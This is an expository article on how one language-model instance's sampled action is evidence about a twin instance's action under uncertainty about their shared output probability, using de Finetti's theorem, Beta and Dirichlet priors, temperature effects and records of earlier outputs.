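# What one model instance's action says about a twin's action when their shared probability is unknown

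## Two samples from one model, with a known and an unknown probability

A language model is a program that takes in a text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A computer produces an answer by drawing at random from those probabilities, so two runs on exactly the same question can end differently. Companies run many copies of one model at once, and sometimes the best action for one run depends on what another run does. Copies don't always give the same answer, but one run's answer can be evidence about another's even though the draws are separate. How strong that evidence is depends on what the person or run assessing it already knows about the probabilities. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out the mathematics for this around 1930.

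The simplest case has two instances of one model, called twins. An instance is one run of the model on one prompt, ending in one sampled output. Both twins get the same prompt, and each must answer A or B without seeing the other's answer.

### From output probabilities to one answer

The last layer of the model gives every token (a word or word fragment) a score. The software divides the scores by a setting called the temperature, exponentiates them, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose A's score is 0.85 higher than B's and every other token scores too low to matter. At temperature 1, A then has a probability of 0.7 and B has a probability of 0.3. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and prints A if it is below 0.7. At temperature 2, A's probability would be only about 0.60. At temperature 0, the software skips the draw and always picks the token with the highest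 score.

The action probability, θ, is the chance that this model, with this prompt and these sampling settings, produces a given action, here the answer A. For a one-token answer, θ is a number in the output layer. If the model writes reasoning first, θ is the sum of the probabilities of every possible text that ends in A, where each text's probability is the product of its token probabilities. That sum is too large to compute for a long answer, but it has a definite value, and ten thousand runs will usually estimate it to within a percentage point.

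### Two observers

An observer who has worked out that θ is 0.7 has credence 0.7 that the second instance will answer A. Her credence stays at 0.7 whether she sees the first instance answer A or B, because she could only have learned about θ from that answer, and she already knows θ.

A second observer knows only that θ is either 0.1 or 0.9, and he gives each value an even chance. Perhaps he has heard that the model has a firm habit on questions like this one but not which way the habit runs. Before any answer comes in, his credence in an A is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. Then the first instance answers A. That was nine times as likely under θ = 0.9 as under θ = 0.1, so his credence in θ = 0.9 goes from 0.5 to 0.9. His credence that the second instance also answers A becomes

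0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

After a B it would have dropped to 0.18. The difference between the two figures, 0.64, is the twin correlation. A short formula gives this correlation for any prior, meaning any probability distribution over θ that doesn't yet take the first answer into account.

| What the observer knows | Credence in A at the start | Second A, after a first A | Second A, after a first B | Both A |
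|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| θ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| θ = 0.1 or 0.9, even chance | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

Someone who knows that θ is 0.5 and someone who thinks θ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 give the same odds on the first answer. Their odds on the second answer differ only after they have seen the first.

Two runs of one model can be correlated for an observer who doesn't know their shared probability and independent for one who does, and neither observer is mistaken. This is true even though the random draws are separate and nothing passes from one run to the other. The mathematics wiki nLab discusses the same issue for a coin of unknown bias in its entry *de Finetti's theorem*. Past flips carry information about the bias, and so about future flips, although people want to call the flips independent because "a coin has no memory".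 Someone who already knows the bias exactly learns nothing more about future flips from past ones.

Three definitions keep this straight.

- Two answers are *independent* for an observer if her credence that both are A equals the product of her credences in each, and likewise for the other combinations. The second observer fails this test, since 0.41 is not 0.5 × 0.5.
- They are *conditionally independent given θ* if the product rule holds once the observer supposes a particular value of θ. He passes this one. Supposing θ = 0.9, his credence in two As is 0.81, which is 0.9 × 0.9.
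- A sequence of answers is *exchangeable* for an observer if his joint probability for it stays the same when its members change places.

His beliefs are exchangeable too. He gives A-then-B and B-then-A the same probability, 0.09. With three runs, he gives two As and a B a probability of 0.045 wherever the B falls, and three As a probability of 0.365. For a given θ, any particular sequence of n answers with s As has probability θ^s(1 − θ)^(n−s), which depends on the number of As but not on their order. The same is therefore true of the average over his two values of θ.

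Exchangeability greatly restricts what a person can believe. Stating arbitrary beliefs about ten yes/no answers takes 1,023 numbers, while stating exchangeable beliefs takes ten, according to Poirier's *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* (2010), an introduction for economists.

### De Finetti's theorem

So uncertainty about a fixed θ leads to exchangeable beliefs. De Finetti proved the converse, which is much less obvious. Write 1 for an A and 0 for a B, and let X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on be an endless sequence of such answers. If someone's beliefs about the sequence are exchangeable, then there is a probability distribution F on the interval from 0 to 1 such that, for every n and every particular run of answers x₁, …, xₙ containing s ones,

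$$P(X_1 = x_1, \dots, X_n = x_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}\, dF(\theta).$$

Exchangeable beliefs are those of someone who thinks that there is one fixed θ, that the answers are independent draws from it, and that F describes how likely each value of θ is. *Computable de Finetti measures* (2009) describes a coin whose bias somebody draws at random once and then keeps for every flip. The theorem also covers the observer who knows that θ is 0.7, because her F puts all its probability on 0.7.

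One way to see why exchangeability implies a θ is to consider long samples. Take a block of N runs and suppose that M of them answer A. For someone with exchangeable beliefs, every arrangement of those M answers within the block is equally likely. The first two runs are then like two balls drawn at random, without replacement, from an urn with M balls marked A and the rest marked B. With 9 As in a block of 10, the chance that the first two runs both answer A is 9/10 × 8/9 = 0.8. With 900 in a block of 1,000, it is 0.8099. As the block grows and the share of As stays at 0.9, the chance approaches 0.81, which is what two independent draws at θ = 0.9 would give. The observer does not know M, so he averages over his credences about it. The remaining step is to show that, as the blocks get longer, his credences about the share M/N settle into a fixed distribution, F. θ is the share of As in the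 very long run.

Cifarelli and Regazzini (1996), in *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics*, credit this line of proof to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin; de Finetti's own first proof used Fourier transforms. Kirsch (2018), in *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem*, gives a shorter proof. He shows that the average of θ^k under F must equal the credence that the first k answers are all A. For the observer who gives equal credence to 0.1 and 0.9, those credences are 0.5, 0.41, 0.365 and so on, and the full list determines F. A person with exchangeable credences about what the runs will do therefore has a prior over θ, even if they have never thought about θ. Poirier accordingly phrases the theorem so that the prior's existence is a conclusion rather than an assumption.

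The theorem requires a sequence that could continue forever, and it can fail for short sequences that nobody could extend. This is not a major problem for a model, because anyone with access can run the prompt again.

De Finetti presented the result at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Bologna in 1928 and worked it out at more length in the early 1930s. According to Cifarelli and Regazzini, Jules Haag had already defined the same notion at the Toronto congress in 1924, with an incomplete proof, and de Finetti arrived at it independently. De Finetti called such events "equivalent", and the word "exchangeable" came later, from George Pólya or Maurice Fréchet. The best-known statement of his views is *La prévision* (1937), a long paper in French that extended the theorem beyond yes/no events and built a philosophy of induction on it.

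### Is θ a fact about the model?

De Finetti would not have liked the phrase "there is one fixed θ", because he held that all probabilities are somebody's degrees of expectation. Berkovitz explains in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* that de Finetti rejected the idea that a person's credences are guesses about objective probabilities. He valued the theorem because it let him do without "unknown probabilities". Statisticians could still write θ in their formulas, but the content was their credences about observable outcomes, and θ was a convenience for organising them. Poirier calls θ a "mathematical fiction" on this view. Under the theorem, the observer must have a θ in his personal picture of the world, but whether anything physical corresponds to it is left open.

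The other view is that some probabilities are objective features of the world. *The subjective theory*, a textbook chapter on Ramsey and de Finetti, gives the example of a uranium isotope, whose chance of decaying within a year looks as objective as its mass. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who came to the subjective theory at about the same time as de Finetti, accepted both objective and subjective probabilities, but de Finetti accepted only subjective ones.

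Cifarelli and Regazzini report de Finetti's comparison of an urn of unknown composition with an unfair coin, which helps to decide how to treat a language model. Draws from the urn (with replacement) and tosses of the coin are both exchangeable, and the formulas are identical. But somebody can open the urn and count the balls, so it makes sense to have a credence about its composition. De Finetti thought that hypotheses about the coin's "unknown probability" had no objective meaning, because nobody can find it by opening the coin.

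A model looks a lot more like the urn. The weights, the prompt and the sampling settings fix θ, and for a one-token answer, anyone with the weights can run the model once and read off θ. For a long answer, calculating θ would take too much computation. In the preface to his 1974 treatise, which the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles quotes in *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, de Finetti allows uncertainty about things that one could in principle compute but is unable or unwilling to. Uncertainty about a model's θ fits that description well, so he would have had little trouble with a prior over it.

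So a strict follower of de Finetti can accept θ as a real quantity here, but part of his view still applies. Moving from "the output layer has 0.7 for A" to "my credence in A should be 0.7" takes a further judgement, just as an urn's composition gives the chance of drawing a white ball only to someone who thinks each ball is equally likely to be drawn. The random numbers usually come from a deterministic algorithm that starts from a seed. Anyone who knew the seed could predict the answer outright, but 0.7 is the right credence for someone who does not know it.

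The 0.82 is the same on both readings. But on the realist reading, a prior about a model can be badly wrong, and other people can check it. If the output layer assigns A a probability of 0.5, the observer who was sure it was either 0.1 or 0.9 had coherent beliefs but was wrong about the model.

### The instance's own answer

De Finetti meant exchangeability to capture something that people observe repeatedly under the same conditions. Two instances of one model on one prompt come about as close to this as anything does. They share weights, prompt and settings, so they have the same θ. Their random draws are separate unless they share a seed, so once θ is given, learning one answer doesn't change the probability of the other. This makes the answers exchangeable for anyone who is unsure of θ and cannot tell the runs apart in any way that matters. That conclusion doesn't require de Finetti's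 theorem. The theorem shows that someone who has never heard of temperatures and output layers, and simply sees no difference between one run and the next, also has to reason as if about an unknown θ.

To reject the judgement that the runs are exchangeable, an observer needs some information that distinguishes them. Poirier makes the general point that arguing against exchangeability means admitting to knowing something about the trials beyond the data. The observer might learn that the operator raised the temperature between the runs, or that the company switched to a new version of the model. A suspicion that order matters would also be grounds for rejecting exchangeability. De Finetti's example was a series of trials whose results strictly alternate between favourable and unfavourable. Someone who judges the trials exchangeable makes the same forecast after ten alternating results as after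 five As and five Bs in an irregular order. If he starts to expect the alternation to continue, he no longer judges them exchangeable. With separate runs of a model, he would need a reason to expect that, because nothing carries over from one run to the next.

The observer can also be one of the two instances, and it may well be unsure of its own θ. The weights determine θ, but the instance has to reason from the text it reads and writes, and θ does not appear there. (An instance's credence here means the probability it would assign if it reasoned correctly from the information it has.) If its prior is again 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, and it has just answered A, its credence that its twin answers A should rise from 0.5 to 0.82, exactly as if it had read that A in a log of another instance's run. The two answers belong to an exchangeable sequence, so knowing which one is its own gives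 the instance no information about θ.

The instance's reasoning is sampled text, just like its final letter, so the whole output is one draw from the model, even though reasoning to a conclusion may seem different from watching a coin land. The twin's reasoning comes from the same distribution, and θ already accounts for every line of reasoning that could lead to an A. The instance does have more evidence than the letter alone, because it has seen its whole train of thought. Its A is stronger evidence about the twin than a bare A would be if it used an argument that almost any run would find, and weaker evidence if it got there through an odd slip partway. In either case, an outside reader with the same prior and the same transcript should arrive at the same credence about the twin.

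## An instance with no record of its past behaviour

Suppose an instance has never seen the output of any other run on its prompt. It has a prior over θ and has just answered A. The prior's mean μ and variance v determine how far that answer should move its credence about the twin. The mean is also the instance's credence in an A before it sees any answer, and the variance is the average squared distance between θ and μ.

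### How far one action moves the credence

For a given θ, the chance that both instances answer A is θ². Averaged over the prior, that comes to μ² + v, because the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. Dividing by μ, the chance that the instance itself answers A, gives

$$P(\text{twin does A} \mid \text{I do A}) = \frac{\mu^2 + v}{\mu} = \mu + \frac{v}{\mu}.$$

If the instance answers B instead, the relevant chance is that of a B followed by the twin's A. For a given θ this is θ(1 − θ), which averages to μ − μ² − v. Dividing by 1 − μ gives

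$$P(\text{twin does A} \mid \text{I do not}) = \mu - \frac{v}{1-\mu}.$$

The twin correlation is the difference between the two:

$$\rho = \frac{v}{\mu} + \frac{v}{1-\mu} = \frac{v}{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

For the observer who gave even odds to 0.1 and 0.9, μ = 0.5 and v = 0.16, so the formula gives 0.64, as before.

An instance that knows θ has v = 0 and therefore ρ = 0. Because θ is between 0 and 1, θ² is never larger than θ. The average of θ² is therefore at most μ, so v is at most μ − μ² and ρ is at most 1. For ρ to equal 1, θ² must equal θ for every value the instance considers possible, so each of those values must be 0 or 1. Such an instance knows that every run gives the same answer, but it doesn't know which answer until it has given one.

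ρ can also be read as the share of the uncertainty about an answer that comes from not knowing θ. If an A counts as 1 and a B as 0, the variance of a single answer is μ(1 − μ). Of that, v comes from not knowing θ, and the rest, the average of θ(1 − θ), comes from the random draw.

### Beta priors

The Beta distribution is the usual way to describe uncertainty about a probability θ. It has two positive parameters, a and b, a density proportional to θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b−1), and a mean of a/(a + b).

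An urn shows how it works. Start with a balls marked A and b balls marked B. Draw one at random, then put it back together with a new ball of the same mark, and repeat. The draws from this "Pólya urn" are exchangeable, and as Poirier notes, the prior that de Finetti's theorem assigns to them is a Beta distribution. After one A, a + 1 of the a + b + 1 balls are marked A. After one B, only a of them are. The two conditional credences are therefore (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) and a/(a + b + 1), and

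$$\rho = \frac{1}{a+b+1}.$$

One extra ball makes much more difference to an urn that started with two balls than to one that started with twenty. The formula also holds when a and b are not whole numbers.

All four priors in this table have a mean of 0.5, so they give the same odds on the first answer.

| Prior over θ | Chance that θ is below 0.1 or above 0.9 | Twin does A, after own A | Twin does A, after own B | ρ |
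|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(10, 10) | under 0.001% | 11/21 ≈ 0.52 | 10/21 ≈ 0.48 | 1/21 ≈ 0.05 |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 20% | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 41% | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| θ is 0 or 1, even chance | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The value of ρ depends on how far the possible values of θ lie from μ, so the table is not a scale of ignorance with the most ignorant instance at the bottom. When μ is 0.5, ρ is the average of 4(θ − 0.5)², so a possible θ of 0.6 contributes 0.04, a θ of 0.9 contributes 0.64, and a θ of 1 contributes 1. An instance that has no idea where θ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and spreads its credence evenly over that range, has a ρ of only about 0.05.

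The instance in the bottom row knows that the model always takes the same action on this prompt. The only thing it doesn't know is which of the two actions that is. If an operator tells an instance that the temperature is 0, its ρ should usually go up, so learning more about its situation can raise ρ. Ignorance raises ρ when the instance thinks the model has a firm habit but doesn't know what that habit is.

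### Surprising actions

The two conditional credences also equal μ + ρ(1 − μ) after an A and μ − ρμ after a B. So an A raises the credence by a fraction ρ of its distance from 1, and a B lowers it by the same fraction of its distance from 0. If A was unlikely to begin with, an A raises the credence much more than a B lowers it.

Take a model that seldom refuses harmless requests. Let A be a refusal, and let the instance's prior be Beta(0.1, 1.9), which has μ = 0.05 and ρ = 1/3. If the instance refuses, its credence that the twin refuses goes from 0.05 to about 0.37. If it complies, the credence goes from 0.05 to about 0.03. The upward move is 19 times as large as the downward one. It is also 19 times less likely, so the expected change is zero, as it has to be. (An instance that expected its credence to rise should have raised it already.)

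Even after refusing, the instance should think its twin probably complied. With μ = 0.05, the twin is more likely than not to have refused only if ρ is above 0.47.

The same 5% is also compatible with very different values of ρ. Suppose the instance thinks that one in twenty prompts of this kind always triggers a refusal and the others never do. Then ρ is 1, and its own refusal makes it certain that the twin refuses too. If it thinks the model refuses every such prompt at random one time in twenty, ρ is 0 and its refusal is no evidence about the twin. The instance can't tell which of these cases it is in just from knowing how rare the action is.

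### Temperature and a one-token answer

The log-odds of A is the natural logarithm of θ/(1 − θ). For a one-token answer at temperature 1, it is A's score minus B's. The software divides every score by the temperature T, which also divides the log-odds by T.

Suppose an instance knows that the two scores differ by 1 but not which answer has the higher score, and it considers both possibilities equally likely. Then θ is either 1/(1 + e^(−1/T)) or one minus that, and ρ is (2θ − 1)².

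| Temperature | θ if the model leans to A | θ if it leans to B | Twin does A, after own A | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The model's weights and the instance's uncertainty about them are the same in every row. At a high temperature, random sampling mostly hides a slight lean in the weights towards one answer, but the same lean determines the answer in nearly every run when the temperature is low, so a single answer shows which way the weights lean.

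Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. *DoubtLess* (2026), a paper on shortening models' reasoning, gives the settings recommended for the Qwen3 models when they reason: a temperature of 0.6, the 20 most probable tokens, and within those the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95. The last rule, called top-p sampling, can make a likely answer certain. In the bottom row of the table, the favoured answer has a probability of 0.98, so a 0.95 cutoff would remove the other answer and ρ would be exactly 1. At a temperature of 0.6, the favoured answer has a probability of 0.84, so both answers remain possible.

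But a lower temperature doesn't always raise ρ. Suppose the instance knows that the model favours A but not whether the log-odds are +1 or +3. At temperature 1, ρ is about 0.09. At temperature 0.25, θ is above 0.98 in both cases, and ρ drops to about 0.009. The twin will almost certainly answer A, but the instance expected that before giving its own answer.

### Answers that follow a chain of reasoning

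When a model reasons before it answers, the software applies the temperature to each token of the reasoning separately. θ is still the sum of the probabilities of every text that ends in A, and that sum can respond to temperature very differently from the probability of a single token.

A hypothetical model can produce only three texts. At temperature 1, the two that end in A have a probability of 0.3 each and the one that ends in B has a probability of 0.4, so θ is 0.6. If the answer were a single token, lowering the temperature to 0.25 would raise θ to 0.84.

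How lowering the temperature changes θ here depends on where the three texts diverge. If all three start with different words, a low temperature favours the likeliest first word, which leads to B, so θ falls to 0.39 at temperature 0.25 and to 0 at temperature 0. If the two A texts share a first word and diverge only at the second, the shared word has a probability of 0.6 and is the likeliest, so θ rises to 0.84 at temperature 0.25 and to 1 at temperature 0. The three texts' probabilities at temperature 1 are the same in both cases.

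An instance running at temperature 0.25 that knew its θ at temperature 1 was 0.6 would have a ρ of 0 for a one-token answer, because it could calculate its θ at 0.25. For the three texts, its ρ would be 0.21 if it gave even odds to the two ways they could diverge.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that sampling at a low temperature generally differs from raising the probability of each complete text to a power and rescaling. They call the belief that the two are the same a common misconception. The power method would give 0.39 in both versions of the example. *Power-SMC* (2026) attributes the difference to the rescaling, which temperature sampling does at every token and the power method does once, over complete texts.

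The tension between one very likely text and several moderately likely ones also arises outside toy examples. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) sharpened the distribution over complete texts by a power of four for three models on three benchmarks, then took the most common answer among several samples. Accuracy fell in seven of the nine combinations, by as much as 18.5 percentage points. They attribute this to sharpening, which can favour a single likely text with a wrong answer over several less likely texts that share the right one.

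There may also be no single token whose log-odds an instance could use. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning off at various points and sampled many continuations from each to show how the probabilities of the final answers change along the way. In one of their examples, the answer 12 is the most likely at first, but 18 overtakes it. They also measured how far through the reasoning one answer's probability rises above 80% and stays there. This point varied about twice as much within one model's work on one benchmark as between models. The temperature on the final letter may hardly matter by the time the model prints it.

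Moderate temperatures sometimes have little effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values in models' answers, found no statistically significant difference between temperature 0 and the vendors' recommended settings for any of eleven models. It compared overall scores, so changes in individual answers could have cancelled out. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), a small DeepSeek reasoning model answered each question three times at temperature 0.6 and gave the same answer all three times on 93% of its questions.

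Agreement between instances points to a high ρ only when an instance could not have predicted the answer. Two instances asked for 2 + 2 will both answer 4, and neither learns anything about the other from its own answer. The agreement between DeepSeek instances does not show a high ρ either, because the model was also right about 97% of the time. An instance that could solve the problem would have expected its twin to agree before giving its own answer.

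### More than two actions

Often there are more than two things an instance can do. The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta to this case. It has one positive parameter for each action, α₁, α₂ and so on up to α_k, and it corresponds to a Pólya urn with k kinds of ball. Write α₀ for the sum of the parameters. Before the instance acts, its credence that the twin will take action i is α_i/α₀. Afterwards it is

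$$\frac{\alpha_i + 1}{\alpha_0 + 1} \text{ if the instance took action } i, \qquad \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_0 + 1} \text{ if it took another.}$$

So ρ is 1/(α₀ + 1) for every action, however likely or unlikely.

Setting every parameter to 1 gives the uniform prior over all the ways to divide probability among the k actions. Then ρ is 1/(k + 1), which is 1/3 for two actions, 1/11 for ten and 1/101 for a hundred. With ten actions, the instance's credence that the twin matches it rises from 0.10 to only 0.18. If each parameter is 1/k instead, α₀ is always 1 and ρ is always 1/2, so with ten actions the credence rises from 0.10 to 0.55.

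A uniform prior depends on how the instance counts its possible actions. If it counts only cooperating and defecting, ρ is 1/3. If it adds asking a question and declining to answer, ρ is 1/5, although nothing about the model has changed. Merging the three alternatives to cooperating afterwards leaves ρ at 1/5, because the merged prior is Beta(1, 3) rather than Beta(1, 1). It is sensible to group outputs by what matters for the decision and then choose a prior for those groups, because an instance that counted every complete text as a separate action would expect almost no chance of an exact match.

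The Dirichlet prior also doesn't account for similarity between actions. If the instance cooperates, the formula scales down the probability of every other action by the same factor, including "cooperate, but with a warning". But a real model that does one of these is probably more likely to do the other. Representing that requires a prior in which the probabilities of similar actions rise and fall together.

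### Which prior should an instance hold?

An instance that claims to know nothing about its θ still has to pick a prior, and there are at least three candidates. After the instance has answered A, these priors give a credence of 0.67, 0.75 or 1 that its twin also answered A. Differences this large can change what the instance should do in a prisoner's dilemma with its twin.

The uniform prior has the longest history. Thomas Bayes defended it by arguing that, before N trials, every number of successes from 0 to N should be equally likely. As Poirier notes, this implies Beta(1, 1). The main objection is that a prior can't be uniform in every description of the same quantity. A prior that is uniform over θ is not uniform over the log-odds, and a language model's output layer computes scores, which are closer to log-odds.

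For a model, temperature makes this a practical problem. Suppose an instance has a uniform prior over θ for a one-token answer at temperature 1, which gives a ρ of 1/3. The operator then halves the temperature. If the instance keeps its beliefs about the weights and recalculates, its ρ rises to 0.57. If it instead treats itself as ignorant of the new θ and adopts a uniform prior again, it gets 1/3, and the two values can't both be right for the same weights.

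The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule for choosing a prior that gives more weight to regions where a small change in θ is easier to detect in the data. For example, going from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the expected number of As, while going from 0.50 to 0.51 is hard to notice. For yes/no answers, the rule gives Beta(½, ½), and applying it to the log-odds instead of θ gives an equivalent prior. But this consistency holds only across descriptions of the same experiment. Sampling at another temperature is a different experiment, and the rule assigns Beta(½, ½) there too, so the temperature problem remains. It is also unclear why the ease of detecting a change in θ should be evidence about which θ training produced.

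The two-point prior puts all its probability on 0 and 1. One way to arrive at it is through a prior associated with the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, which Poirier lists as the limiting case a = b = 0. Haldane's prior is flat over the log-odds, but its total is infinite, so it isn't a proper probability distribution. As equal values of a and b shrink towards 0, the Beta distribution concentrates near 0 and 1, and ρ approaches 1. A more natural reason for a language model to adopt the two-point prior is the belief that identical weights reading identical text must produce identical output. That would be correct for perfectly repeatable computation at temperature 0, but at ordinary temperatures the output also depends on a random draw.

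Even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, put graduate economics problems to 38 models five times each at temperature 0. On average, the answer changed between 0.6 and 0.7 times over the five runs. The requests went through a gateway to outside providers, so some of the changes may reflect differences in how those providers run the models. But an instance usually can't rule out such differences for its own twin, and a strict two-point prior gives any disagreement a probability of zero.

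The candidate priors can be compared by what they predict about observable answers instead of θ, as de Finetti would have preferred. If someone ran the prompt ten times, the probability that all ten answers would match is 18% under the uniform prior, 35% under Jeffreys and 100% under the two-point prior. An instance may have a view about how likely ten matching answers are even if it has none about Beta distributions. Poirier describes a related proposal by Chaloner and Duncan, who recommended asking people for the most likely number of successes and how much less likely the adjacent numbers are. However, their method assumes that a and b are both above 1, which forces ρ below 1/3, so it is a poor choice for a model that may give the same answer almost every time.

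The instance can also spread its credence over several priors. If the priors have the same mean, the combined ρ is the weighted average of their separate values. Equal weights on the uniform, Jeffreys and two-point priors give a ρ of 0.61. This avoids relying on a single prior, but choosing the weights requires a judgement about how often models behave deterministically.

An instance typically knows that it is a language model, can see whether the question has an obvious answer, and may know roughly how developers set the temperature. None of the three arguments uses this information. A prior based on how real models' answers vary from prompt to prompt would be better than any of these defaults. Without such a prior, an instance choosing between two closely matched options has more reason to lean towards the Jeffreys or two-point value if it expects a low temperature, and towards a value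 well below 1/3 if it expects random sampling to decide the answer.

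## An instance that has seen earlier outputs

Suppose an operator has saved the answers from n earlier runs on a prompt, and the instance reads them before giving its own. These n outputs are its record, and k of them are A. Assume for now that they all come from the instance's own θ and that reading them doesn't change θ.

### Updating on the record

Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior density by the probability of the record, θ^k(1 − θ)^(n−k). For a Beta(a, b) prior, the product is proportional to

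$$\theta^{a+k-1}(1-\theta)^{b+n-k-1},$$

which is the density of Beta(a + k, b + n − k). In terms of the Pólya urn, the record has added k balls marked A and n − k marked B. The earlier formula for a Beta prior then gives

$$\rho = \frac{1}{(a+k)+(b+n-k)+1} = \frac{1}{a+b+n+1}.$$

The k cancels, so ρ depends on the record's length but not on how the record splits between A and B. The split still affects what the instance expects its twin to do. Here are some records for an instance that starts with the uniform prior (a = b = 1).

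| Outputs seen (n) | As among them (k) | Twin does A, before own action | After own A | After own B | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 1/6 |
| 20 | 14 | 0.682 | 0.696 | 0.652 | 1/23 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.6996 | 0.6999 | 0.6989 | 1/1,003 |

A record also makes the choice between the uniform and Jeffreys priors less important. With no record, the correlation between the instance's action and its twin's is 1/3 under the uniform prior and 1/2 under the Jeffreys prior. After 20 outputs, the values are 1/23 and 1/22. Under the two-point prior, a single earlier output reveals what every run does, so the instance's own answer adds no information about its twin's.

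*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a research note on training the model Kimi K2.6, mentions a model that has run experiments on its own weights and so knows exactly how likely it is to cooperate, which makes ρ zero. With a Beta prior and sampled outputs, ρ only approaches zero and is still slightly above it after a thousand outputs. How small ρ has to be before it stops affecting a choice depends on the payoffs.

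### One more entry

The instance's own action counts as much as any single entry in the record. It brings the number of known outputs to n + 1, and because these outputs are exchangeable, only the total number of As matters. If the record has 14 As out of 20 and the instance answers B, its credence that the twin answers A is 15/23. The credence would be the same if the instance had answered A and one of the recorded As had been a B. Changing any one of the 21 outputs from B to A raises the credence by 1/23, which is ρ.

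So an instance that acts after reading a long record learns little from its own action because of what it already knows. If it had acted first and read the record afterwards, its own answer would have made a difference of 1/3 at the time and the last recorded output a difference of 1/23, but its final credence would have been the same. For a decision, though, the relevant ρ is the value when the instance chooses.

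These figures are what an instance should believe, but real models can be far off. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave small open models a record of 100 coin flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. They fitted a version of the Beta rule that multiplies the old counts by a factor γ before adding each new flip. Equal weighting corresponds to γ = 1, but the best fits for eight models ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. Under this rule the total count levels off at 1/(1 − γ), so the newest entry keeps a weight of 1 − γ however long the record gets. An instance that treated its own action as the newest entry would have a ρ of at least 0.09 after a thousand outputs, when the correct value is about 0.001. However, a low γ is useful in this test, because the early flips are misleading by the end.

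*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) kept the coin's bias fixed and compared seven open models' estimates with the uniform-prior answer, (1 + heads)/(2 + flips). The smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. Neither study used current frontier models or showed a model its twins' outputs, so it's unclear how well a current model would estimate the shared probability from those outputs.

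### Outputs seen and twins to be predicted

"Sample size" can mean the number of outputs the instance has seen before acting, or the number of twins whose actions it wants to predict. Of these, only increasing the number of outputs seen reduces ρ.

Suppose an operator runs a thousand twins at once and the instance has seen none of their answers. With the uniform prior, its credence that any particular twin answers A is 2/3 after it answers A itself and 1/3 after it answers B, the same as with a single twin. The expected share of As among the thousand is also 2/3 or 1/3. But adding twins makes unanimity less likely. After the instance answers A, the chance that all m twins do the same is 2/(m + 2), which is 2/3 for one twin, 1/6 for ten and 1/501 for a thousand.

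Past runs also don't change ρ if the instance hasn't seen them. Even if the model answered this prompt a million times last year, an instance with no access to the logs still has a ρ of 1/3.

### When a record raises the correlation

With a Beta prior, every output the instance sees lowers ρ, but this isn't true of some other priors. Suppose the instance is almost sure that the model answers this prompt like a fair coin, but slightly suspects that the model always gives the same answer. It puts 0.98 on θ = 0.5 and 0.01 each on θ = 0 and θ = 1. Then μ is 0.5, v is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, and ρ is 0.02.

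Now it reads five outputs, all A. They had a probability of 1 if the model always answers A, 1/32 if it answers like a fair coin, and 0 if it always answers B. The credence that it always answers A becomes

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.98/32} \approx 0.25,$$

and the remaining 0.75 or so is on the fair coin. This gives μ ≈ 0.62, v ≈ 0.046 and ρ ≈ 0.20. Five more pieces of data have made the instance's own action about ten times as informative, because they turned a remote suspicion into a serious possibility.

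| Identical As seen | Credence that the model always answers A | Twin does A, after own A | After own B | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.9999 | 0.99998 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the As continue, ρ approaches one half. A single B would prove that the model doesn't always answer A and would return the credence to 0.5. But after twenty As, the instance has only about a 1 in 21,000 chance of answering B, so the high ρ mostly reflects what it would learn from an action it almost certainly won't take.

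Schwarz makes a good philosophical case for priors of this kind in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, a 2025 blog post. After twenty coin flips that strictly alternate between heads and tails, he would expect the alternation to continue, and he thinks any rational person should give some credence to the possibility that a sequence follows a deterministic pattern. He tentatively proposes setting aside a share of the prior for a finite list of such patterns, with less for the complicated ones, and applying de Finetti's theorem to the rest.

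A pattern with a tiny prior probability can come to dominate the prediction. Suppose someone puts a probability of one in a million on the sequence "A, B, A, B and so on" and the rest on the uniform prior. After twenty answers that fit this pattern, her credence that the next one is A is about 0.90, compared with 0.5 under the uniform prior alone.

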